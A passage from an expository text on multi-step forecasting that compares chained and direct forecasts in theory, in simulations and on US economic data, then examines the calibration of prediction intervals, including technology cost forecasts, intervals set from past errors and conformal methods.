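The proof compares the methods in pairs. The one-step regression reaches the Cramér–Rao bound, a lower limit on the variance of an estimator, so fitting the same model to multi-step errors cannot improve on it. This intermediate method improves on direct fitting because it imposes the true restriction that the coefficients for later periods follow from those for one period. The gap between chaining and direct fitting grows with the horizon. For a single quantity without inputs, the gap disappears as A approaches 1, and the two variance formulas above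 become equal.

If the measurement shows only part of the state, or is noisy, some error remains however long the record is. The order then reverses, with direct fitting best and chaining worst. Direct fitting does not restrict the coefficients, so with unlimited data it finds the best ones. The intermediate method finds the best coefficients of the chained form. Chaining also uses that form but fits its coefficients to the first period only, so over all H periods it cannot do better than the intermediate method.

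Somalwar and colleagues checked both results in simulations with a five-step horizon, averaging over 2,500 datasets for records of up to 3,000 observations. The system had two parts and the matrix

A = [a 1; 0 0.75],

with a equal to 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9. When the forecaster observed both parts exactly, chaining had the smallest excess error for every value of a. When the forecaster observed only the first part, with noise of variance 1, direct fitting had the smallest long-run error and chaining the largest. In both cases the errors approached the values predicted by the theory.

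### When a chained forecast is too persistent

Another of their examples uses the matrix from the tank and its inflow, [0.9 1; 0 0.9]. Both parts of the state receive process noise of variance 1, and the forecaster measures only the first part, the contents of the tank, with noise of variance 1. Both eigenvalues of the matrix are 0.9, but the one-step regression gives a coefficient of 0.99.

The coefficient is so high because full tanks usually have high inflows, which keep them full the next day. In the regression, this persistence becomes part of the coefficient on the contents, so chaining carries it forward even after the inflow has returned to normal. After 20 days, the chained coefficient is 0.80, while the best coefficient is 0.37.

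At 20 days, the stationary variances give a mean squared error of 283 for the chained forecast and 233 for the direct one. Always predicting the mean would give 270, which is better than the chained forecast. The chained model's forecast variance is only 97, so its 95% interval contains about 75% of outcomes. The direction of the error depends on what the model leaves out. With the noisy readings, by contrast, the chained forecast returned to the mean too quickly and its intervals were about right.

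### Limits of the theory

These rankings apply to long records. With a short record, the sampling error in the direct coefficients can outweigh the advantage of their smaller bias. In the example with noisy readings, the direct five-step forecast needs a few dozen readings to become more accurate on average than the chained one.

The theory also covers only one kind of misspecification, in which the forecaster treats the latest measurement as the whole state. None of the three methods uses earlier measurements, so the comparison leaves out filters and regressions with several lags, which can remove the cause of the bias. The systems are all stationary, which excludes random walks.

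Somalwar and colleagues found the same two rankings in simulations of one nonlinear system, with 200 datasets of 300 observations and horizons from 5 to 25. In their control experiments, however, when the controller could observe the whole state, the intermediate method gave better forecasts than direct fitting but worse control. With a partly hidden state and a = 0.75, only the controller based on direct forecasts kept the system stable.

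### The evidence from US economic data

An economist cannot work out from theory alone how wrong a particular model is, so Marcellino and colleagues compared chained and direct forecasts on 170 monthly US series from 1959 to 2002, such as industrial output, unemployment, interest rates and prices. For most series they made forecasts from 1979 onwards, each time using only the data up to that month. The models were autoregressions with 4 lags, 12 lags, or a number of lags chosen by a criterion that weighs fit against the number of coefficients.

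The table gives the average ratio of the direct forecast's mean squared error to the chained forecast's. A ratio above 1 favours chaining.

| Series and number of lags | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, wages and money, 4 lags | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Prices, wages and money, 12 lags | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| All other series, 4 lags | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.09 |
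| All other series, 12 lags | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.11 |

For the 135 series outside prices, wages and money, chaining was slightly better, and its advantage grew with the horizon. At 24 months, the direct forecast's error was at least 20% larger than the chained forecast's for about a tenth of all 170 series. These results disagreed with much of the theoretical literature, which had favoured direct forecasts because they are less sensitive to a wrong model. Marcellino and colleagues conclude that direct forecasts usually reduced bias by too little to make up for their extra estimation error.

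The 35 series for prices, wages and money were the exception, but only when the models used few lags. With 4 lags, switching from chained to direct forecasts reduced the average error at 12 months by 13%. Keeping the chained method and using 12 lags reduced it by 20%.

These series behave much like noisy readings of a hidden state. A persistent state plus observation noise produces a series with a moving-average term. The larger that term's coefficient, the more slowly the weights on older readings decline. The coefficient is 0.63 in the hidden-state example, and Marcellino and colleagues estimated values between 0.50 and 0.94 for the eight price and wage series that gained most from direct forecasts. With a coefficient of 0.9, each month gets only 10% less weight than the month after it, so a model with four lags leaves out much of the useful past.

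### Why later comparisons differ

Pesaran and colleagues used the same 170 series but fixed the length of the estimation record. With 10 years of data, chained autoregressions were the most accurate on average. With 20 years, a direct method was best at 3 and 6 months ahead, and chaining was still best at 12 and 24. A longer record reduces the estimation error of both methods, but direct forecasts benefit more because their estimation error is larger on a short record.

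Pesaran and colleagues also simulated a process designed to favour direct forecasts. One variable affected the target only through a chain of two others, so it was useless for forecasting one month ahead but useful at longer horizons. Direct forecasts still beat chained forecasts in only a few cases, and the researchers concluded that the misspecification has to be quite large before direct forecasts do better.

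The comparison also depends on the period studied, not just on sample length. *An Empirical Investigation of Direct and Iterated Multistep Conditional Forecasts* (McCracken and McGillicuddy, 2017) studied forecasts that assume a future path for another variable, as in stress tests of banks. Over roughly the original period, it also found chaining slightly better. For 2003 to 2016, direct forecasts did better than before, especially for prices, wages and money. When the estimation data began in 1984, at the start of a calmer period for the US economy, direct forecasts of these series sometimes had errors at least 20% smaller than those of chained forecasts. For most other series, neither method was clearly ahead. Ordinary forecasts, with no assumed path, showed a similar shift.

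Starting in 1984 instead of 1959 shortens the record, which should have favoured chaining. McCracken and McGillicuddy also tested the chained models and found less evidence of misspecification in the later period, so misspecification, the usual argument for direct forecasts, does not explain the change either. They found some evidence that the fit of the direct models had held up better, but the cause remains uncertain.

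Results elsewhere are mixed too. In *Forecasting unstable processes*, direct forecasts were more accurate for some Taiwanese economic series and less accurate for others. *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), a study of fluctuations in asset prices, uses chained forecasts for its standard econometric models, on the grounds that chaining is usually more accurate unless the model is badly wrong.

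How much direct fitting helps depends on the kind of model error as well as its size. Direct fitting can correct for a missing state variable, too few lags or correlated disturbances, because the past data already include their effects at the chosen horizon. It can't correct for a break that occurs after the forecast is made.

### What direct fitting gives up

Unlike a chained model, separate direct models do not give the covariances between horizons, as *Density forecast transformations* (2024) points out. A company with twelve direct monthly forecasts must therefore make a further assumption to calculate an interval for the year's total. Drawing each month independently is itself such an assumption, as *Interweaving Marginals into Multivariate Sample Paths* (2026) notes.

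The usual way to join direct forecasts for different horizons is with a copula, a function that combines separate distributions into a joint one without changing any of them. *Density forecast transformations* proposes a Gaussian copula. The forecaster draws one standard Gaussian number for each horizon, with chosen correlations between them, then converts each number to its percentile and takes the same percentile of the direct forecast distribution for that horizon. For example, a draw of 1.0 is at the 84th percentile, so the simulated value is the 84th percentile of that month's forecast. Repeating this gives a set of paths from which the forecaster can calculate totals.

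The correlations must come from another source, such as past forecast errors at the different horizons. Perez-Diaz and colleagues warn that a Gaussian copula can underestimate the chance of extreme values in several periods together, and they suggest a Student t copula for such cases.

For large neural networks, the extra step can still take less computation than chaining. *Efficiently Generating Correlated Sample Paths from Multi-step Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) points out that chaining requires a run of the network for every period of every path, or 24,000 runs for 1,000 paths of 24 periods, while its copula method needs only one run.

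Direct forecasts may also be inconsistent with one another. As Marcellino and colleagues note, forecasts of the monthly changes add up to the direct forecast of the total change if every regression uses the same lags and the same months of data. If the forecaster chooses the number of lags separately for each horizon, the twelve monthly forecasts will generally not add up to the direct forecast for the year. A company that plans production from the monthly forecasts and sets its budget from the annual one would be using two different totals.

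## How forecast errors have grown in practice, and intervals set from past errors

Testing whether forecast errors grow with the horizon as the formulas predict requires many forecasts with known outcomes, and a single short record provides few. Most of the technology cost records that Farmer and Lafond used were only 15 or 20 years long, so they combined records from many technologies.

### A test on 53 technologies

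Farmer and Lafond began with 66 series, mainly from a Santa Fe Institute database, covering chemicals, energy, computer hardware, consumer goods, food and DNA sequencing. They kept the 53 that showed significant improvement in a one-sided test at the 10% level and dropped the other 13, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. This selection used the whole of each record, including years that the forecasting test would later treat as the future, so a forecaster at the time could not have known which technologies would qualify.

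For each technology, they made forecasts from every year that had at least five earlier yearly changes. They estimated the drift and the noise variance from the last five changes alone, then forecast the logarithm of the cost for every later year in the record. Five changes is a very small sample, but a short window leaves more years to forecast. The procedure gave 8,212 forecasts, of which 6,391 were for horizons of 20 years or less.

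To compare stable technologies with volatile ones, they divided each error by the standard deviation estimated from the same five changes, then averaged the squared results at each horizon. If yearly changes are independent, the formula for a random walk with an estimated drift gives an average that rises from 2.4 at one year to 200 at twenty.

The errors grew at close to the predicted rate, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. If the errors otherwise had the predicted distribution, a 95% interval that allowed for error in estimating the drift and variance would have contained about 88% of outcomes.

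The forecasts overlapped in the data they used and the years they covered, so ordinary significance tests did not apply. Farmer and Lafond simulated copies of the whole dataset, with the same record lengths, drifts and noise levels, and repeated every forecast on each copy. When the simulated changes were independent, the actual errors were well outside the range that chance could explain. When the changes had a moving-average coefficient of 0.63, the simulated errors closely matched the actual ones for forecasts three or more years ahead. At one and two years, the actual errors were larger, but by no more than chance could explain.

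Correlation raises the errors in this test in two ways. It increases the variance of the forecast errors, by a factor of about 1.7 at long horizons. It also makes neighbouring changes more alike, so the variance estimated from five of them is about 18% too low on average. Together these give a factor of about 2.1. Farmer and Lafond also tried heavy-tailed disturbances, but these mainly increased the errors at short horizons.

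### How far to trust the match

Farmer and Lafond chose the value 0.63 to match the errors, so the match in overall size is not independent evidence for the model. The match in growth is better evidence, because changing this coefficient moves the curve up or down at medium and long horizons but hardly alters its slope.

When Farmer and Lafond estimated the coefficient from the individual cost records, the average was only 0.25. Simulations with that value gave errors that were too small at horizons of one to six years. They thought that the true coefficient probably differs between technologies, which would make a model with one value for all of them misspecified, but the records were too short to tell. Including the coefficient in the central forecasts reduced their errors by only a few percent, so it matters mainly for the intervals.

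At long horizons, costs fell slightly more slowly than forecast. Up to 11 years ahead, this bias was small enough to be due to chance. Beyond that, the evidence of bias is stronger but comes from few technologies. Only nine of the 53 records are long enough for a 20-year forecast. They provide 121 such forecasts, 54 of them for American milk, whose record covers 79 years. Farmer and Lafond report that giving every technology equal weight did not change their results qualitatively.

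They also varied the number of past changes used for each forecast. Errors fell as the number rose from 4 to 16, roughly as the formula predicts for a constant drift. If drifts had changed often, the older data would have made the forecasts worse.

The technologies that improved fastest were the hardest to predict. In a straight-line fit across the 53 technologies, the standard deviation of the yearly noise is about 0.10 for a technology whose logarithmic cost falls by 0.1 a year, and 0.40 for one whose logarithmic cost falls by 0.5 a year.

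### The solar forecast of 2013

Solar modules cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. Farmer and Lafond forecast the price of these modules up to 2030, using a drift of −0.10, a noise standard deviation of 0.15 and the coefficient of 0.63. The table shows their formula's results in 2013 dollars per watt.

| Year | Median | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.25 | 0.05 to 1.23 |
| 2030 | 0.15 | 0.02 to 1.13 |

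They put the chance that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013 at about 5%.

A single outcome can hardly refute a forecast this wide. For example, a price of 10 cents in 2025 would be less than half the median, but only 1.1 standard deviations below it on the logarithmic scale. Checking the forecast every year would add little evidence, because errors in successive years share most of their disturbances. The main evidence that the interval has the right width therefore comes from the other technologies.

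The forecast can also give the probability that solar modules will become cheaper than a competitor. Farmer and Lafond considered a hypothetical technology that cost a third as much as solar modules in 2013 and whose price had no trend. The two median prices meet after (ln 3)/0.1 = 11 years, when the probability reaches 50% regardless of how volatile the competitor's price is. By 2030 the probability is 72% if the competitor's price is constant, and 66% if it is as volatile as the price of solar modules.

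### Forecasts from cumulative production

An experience curve relates unit cost to cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, instead of to time. Each doubling of cumulative production reduces the unit cost by a constant fraction, about 23% for solar modules. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) tested this relationship on 51 of the same technologies. In its model, the yearly change in log cost is a coefficient times the change in log cumulative production, plus noise.

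They again used five past changes for each forecast and assumed that the forecaster knew future production. Despite this extra information, the experience curve's errors were close to those of the random walk with drift. The experience curve did slightly better at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts.

The methods perform alike because the running total of production changes smoothly even when yearly production does not. According to a formula derived by Lafond and colleagues, if production grows by about 10% a year, the variance of the total's growth rate is only about 5% of the variance of production's growth rate. When the total grows at a nearly constant rate, the coefficient times that rate is a drift. For solar modules this product is −0.121 a year, the same as the drift estimated directly from the prices.

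The experience curve is more useful to a government deciding whether to increase production itself, provided that production causes costs to fall. Lafond and colleagues stress that the correlation between production and costs does not establish that it does.

They set the correlation parameter at 0.19, the average from the individual records. Matching it to the forecast errors gave an estimate of about 0.4, but this estimate varied with the window length and the longest horizon included, which they took as a sign that the model was not quite right. At long horizons, the intervals are about 18% wider with a value of 0.63 than with 0.19.

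### How often stated intervals contain the outcome

Interval forecasts of business and economic series also tend to be too narrow. In *Prediction intervals too narrow* (Hyndsight), the statistician Rob Hyndman writes that 95% intervals from exponential smoothing models may contain only 71% to 87% of later values. The figures come from *A state space framework for automatic forecasting using exponential smoothing methods* (Hyndman, Koehler and colleagues, 2002). In the working-paper version, Hyndman and colleagues applied their models to data from the M-competition and M3-competition, two contests that compared forecasting methods on large collections of series.

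If the errors were Gaussian and centred on the forecast, their true standard deviation would be 1.3 times the stated one for coverage of 87%, and 1.85 times for coverage of 71%.

Hyndman attributes the shortfall to the intervals usually leaving out uncertainty about the parameter estimates, the choice of model and whether the process will change. For example, two functions in the same R package fit a random walk with drift, but only one includes the uncertainty in the drift. With 50 observations and a horizon of 40 periods, as in Hyndman's example, including it makes the interval about 35% wider.

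Chatfield adds two other reasons. The errors may be lopsided or heavy-tailed, and a model that uses outside influences may need forecasts of them. An unusual value shortly before the forecast can also distort both the central forecast and its interval.

Complicated models can make the problem worse. Chatfield describes a test of neural networks on a well-known series of airline data, in which the standard deviation of one-step errors was typically about twice as large on new data as on the data used for fitting. The ratio was larger for models with more parameters, although they fitted the original data better. Intervals set by human judgement are also generally too narrow.

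Chatfield prefers 90% or perhaps 80% intervals, which depend less on the extreme tails. This helps if the assumed distribution has the wrong shape, but not if its standard deviation is wrong. If the true standard deviation is 1.5 times the stated one, a 95% interval contains 81% of outcomes and an 80% interval only 61%.

### How the estimated noise sets the width

The width of an interval depends strongly on the estimated process noise. In the study of American death rates by Li and colleagues, joint estimation gave a noise variance 3.8 times the two-stage estimate, which almost doubles this noise's contribution to the forecast standard deviation.

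If that noise were the only source of error and the larger estimate were correct, 95% intervals based on the smaller estimate would contain about 68% of outcomes. If instead the smaller estimate were correct, 95% intervals based on the larger one would contain nearly all outcomes. The estimated measurement noise was similar in the two models, so it did not offset the difference.

In the two-stage method, Li and colleagues also combined separate annual and monthly forecasts into a weighted average, which narrowed the intervals further. They based the weights on one-step errors and used them at every horizon, so the intervals may not widen enough at longer horizons. They warn that the narrower intervals do not show better calibration. The published comparison covers forecasts for 2015 to 2019, made in mid-2015. Five yearly outcomes are too few to show which width is right, especially since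 errors at different ages and in neighbouring years tend to be correlated.

The errors in the central forecasts grew fairly slowly with the horizon. For forecasts made with data up to February, the joint model's average absolute error rose from 5.2% for the current year to 6.8% for the fifth year. A separate model of annual data started at the same level and reached 9.0%. In a random walk from a known starting value, the typical error would more than double between the first year and the fifth. Observation noise can explain slower growth because it does not accumulate.

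### Intervals from past forecast errors

A forecaster can set intervals without the theoretical variance by measuring how far past forecasts were from the outcomes at each horizon. Chatfield credits an early version of this method to Williams and Goodman, who in 1971 applied it to monthly numbers of business telephone lines. They fitted a model to the first part of the record, forecast the rest, then added one observation and repeated these steps. The errors were closer to a skewed gamma distribution than to a Gaussian, so Williams and Goodman set the intervals from percentiles of the errors.

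Lee and Scholtes (2013), in *Empirical prediction intervals revisited*, analyse a version with a fixed window. With 120 observations, a window of 30 and a horizon of k periods, it works as follows:

1. Fit the model to observations 1 to 30 and forecast observation 30 + k.
2. Subtract the forecast from the outcome and record the error.
3. Move the window forward by one period and repeat until the record ends.
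4. Forecast the future from the latest 30 observations, and add the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the recorded errors to get the ends of a 95% interval.

This gives 90 errors at one step and 81 at ten steps. The errors include the effects of noise, estimated parameters and a wrong model. An interval set from them also corrects for bias. If the forecaster has left out an upward drift of 2 units per period, past outcomes ten periods ahead will have been about 20 units above their forecasts on average, and the new interval will move up by about the same amount.

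Lee and Scholtes prove that the coverage approaches the stated level as the record grows, even if the forecasting model is wrong or the forecasts come from human judgement. The main condition is that the process is stationary and its long-run averages settle at their true values. The window must also have a fixed length. If it grows, early forecasts contain more estimation error than later ones, so the errors do not all come from the same distribution.

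The guarantee applies only to coverage averaged over all situations. Suppose that errors have a standard deviation of 2 in calm periods and 8 in turbulent ones, and that the two kinds of period are equally common. An interval of ±13.2 contains 95% of outcomes overall, but nearly 100% in calm periods and only 90% in turbulent ones. A forecaster who knows which kind of period is coming could do better with a separate interval for each.

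Lee and Scholtes compared these intervals with theoretical ones on simulated records of 120 observations. The table gives the percentage of outcomes that fell inside nominal 80% intervals when the disturbances were Gaussian. The last row is for a forecaster who added a constant error of one noise standard deviation to every forecast.

| True process and model used | Theoretical, 1 step | Past errors, 1 step | Theoretical, 10 steps | Past errors, 10 steps |
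|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 0.85, correct model | 79 | 78 | 74 | 73 |
| A = 0.85, random walk assumed | 80 | 78 | 92 | 76 |
| Random walk, mean reversion assumed | 78 | 78 | 67 | 71 |
| A = 0.85, constant bias | 59 | 78 | 69 | 74 |

Intervals set from past errors had slightly lower coverage than theoretical intervals when the model was right, and stayed closer to 80% when the model was badly wrong. They also helped when the disturbances had a lopsided exponential distribution. With those disturbances, A = 0.85 and the correct model, theoretical 80% intervals contained 89% of simulated outcomes one step ahead, compared with 78% for intervals set from percentiles of past errors. The guarantee does not cover the third row, because a random walk is not stationary, and coverage there was still well below 80% at ten steps.

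Testing the model first often would not have prevented these mistakes. With A = 0.85 and 120 observations, a standard test failed to reject a random walk in about 70% of the simulated records.

### Smoothing across horizons

At long horizons the recorded errors overlap heavily. In the procedure above, the 81 ten-step errors cover only nine separate ten-step periods. A standard deviation estimated from nine independent errors is typically off by about a quarter. Estimates of the extreme percentiles are even less certain, because only about two of the 81 errors lie beyond each end of a 95% interval.

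The estimated spread can therefore fall from one horizon to the next by chance, even when the true spread rises. Chatfield suggests smoothing the estimates, perhaps by averaging the values at neighbouring horizons.

Krüger and Plett needed such a method for forecasts of annual economic growth. Their German data contained 1,307 forecasts with 525 different horizons, measured in weeks before the end of the year being forecast. That left an average of only 2.5 errors per horizon, so they fitted smooth curves to all the errors together. In the simplest version, the errors are Gaussian and their standard deviation at horizon h is

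σₕ = θ₁/(1 + exp(−(h − θ₂)/θ₃)).

The curve rises towards the limit θ₁ and reaches half of it at horizon θ₂, while θ₃ controls how gradual the rise is. So the forecaster estimates three numbers for the spread instead of a separate one for each horizon.

In Krüger and Plett's hypothetical example for Germany, a forecaster in mid-September predicts growth of 2.1% for the current year and 1.7% for the next. The 80% intervals are about ±0.35 and ±2 percentage points, a difference in uncertainty that the central forecasts alone don't show. In tests on German and American data, the coverage of their intervals was close to the stated level. But the German forecasts are for only 32 different years, and errors for the same year tend to be related, so the data contain much less information than 1,307 independent errors would.

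Pooling several series can provide more independent information. Farmer and Lafond divided each error by the standard deviation their formula gave for its horizon, then combined the errors from all the technologies into one distribution. This gives thousands of errors, but it depends on the formula and assumes that the technologies behave alike after scaling.

### Conformal intervals

Conformal methods use past errors to set the width of an interval and guarantee its coverage without assuming a particular distribution. In the basic version, the forecaster ranks n past errors by absolute size. If the new error is exchangeable with them, meaning that every order of the n + 1 errors is equally likely, then the new error is equally likely to have any of the n + 1 ranks.

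With 19 past errors, for example, the new error has a 1 in 20 chance of being the largest in absolute value. An interval that extends by the largest past absolute error on each side of the forecast therefore has 95% coverage, apart from ties. With nine past errors, the same method guarantees only 90% coverage, and no finite interval based on the ranks of those errors can guarantee 95%.

Forecast errors are often not exchangeable, because they overlap at long horizons and their size can change over time. Adaptive conformal methods respond by adjusting the interval width as outcomes arrive. In one simple version, the forecaster starts with a half-width q and chooses a step size η. If an outcome falls outside the interval (a miss), q increases by 0.95η, and if it falls inside (a hit), q decreases by 0.05η. With η = 2, a miss adds 1.9 and a hit subtracts 0.1, so 19 hits cancel one miss.

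Adding up the changes over T periods gives

final q − initial q = η × (number of misses − 0.05T),

and therefore

miss rate = 0.05 + (final q − initial q)/(ηT).

If the errors never exceed some limit, q can't grow forever, because misses stop once q is above that limit. It also can't fall far below zero, because a negative half-width always counts as a miss. The last term therefore shrinks towards zero as T grows, and the long-run miss rate is 5%. This holds even if the errors are non-stationary or dependent and the forecasting model is wrong.

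The guarantee applies only to the long-run average, so it allows long runs of misses. Suppose the one-step errors in the running example have a standard deviation of 5 and the half-width is 9.8. If the standard deviation suddenly doubles, coverage drops to about 67%. With η = 2, the half-width takes about 17 periods to reach 15 on average, and coverage is then only 87%. A larger η would speed up the adjustment but make the width jump more after every miss.

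Adjustment is even slower at long horizons, because the forecaster must wait ten periods to learn whether a ten-step interval missed the outcome, and issues nine more forecasts in the meantime.

### When the future is unlike the past

Intervals set from past errors can allow for sudden changes only if the record contains such changes. Farmer and Lafond's data include several clear breaks in cost trends, which contributed to the measured errors. However, Lafond and colleagues warn that the data probably have a strong sample bias, because they consist of examples that researchers had already chosen to publish. Breaks may be more common or larger among technologies that were left out.

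Chatfield expects every method of computing intervals to fail if the underlying structure changes suddenly. Forecasters sometimes exclude such changes from their data on purpose. Li and colleagues ended their data in 2019 because they considered deaths during the pandemic unrepresentative, so neither of their noise estimates reflects such a shock. If the wider intervals are wide enough to cover another pandemic, that is a coincidence.
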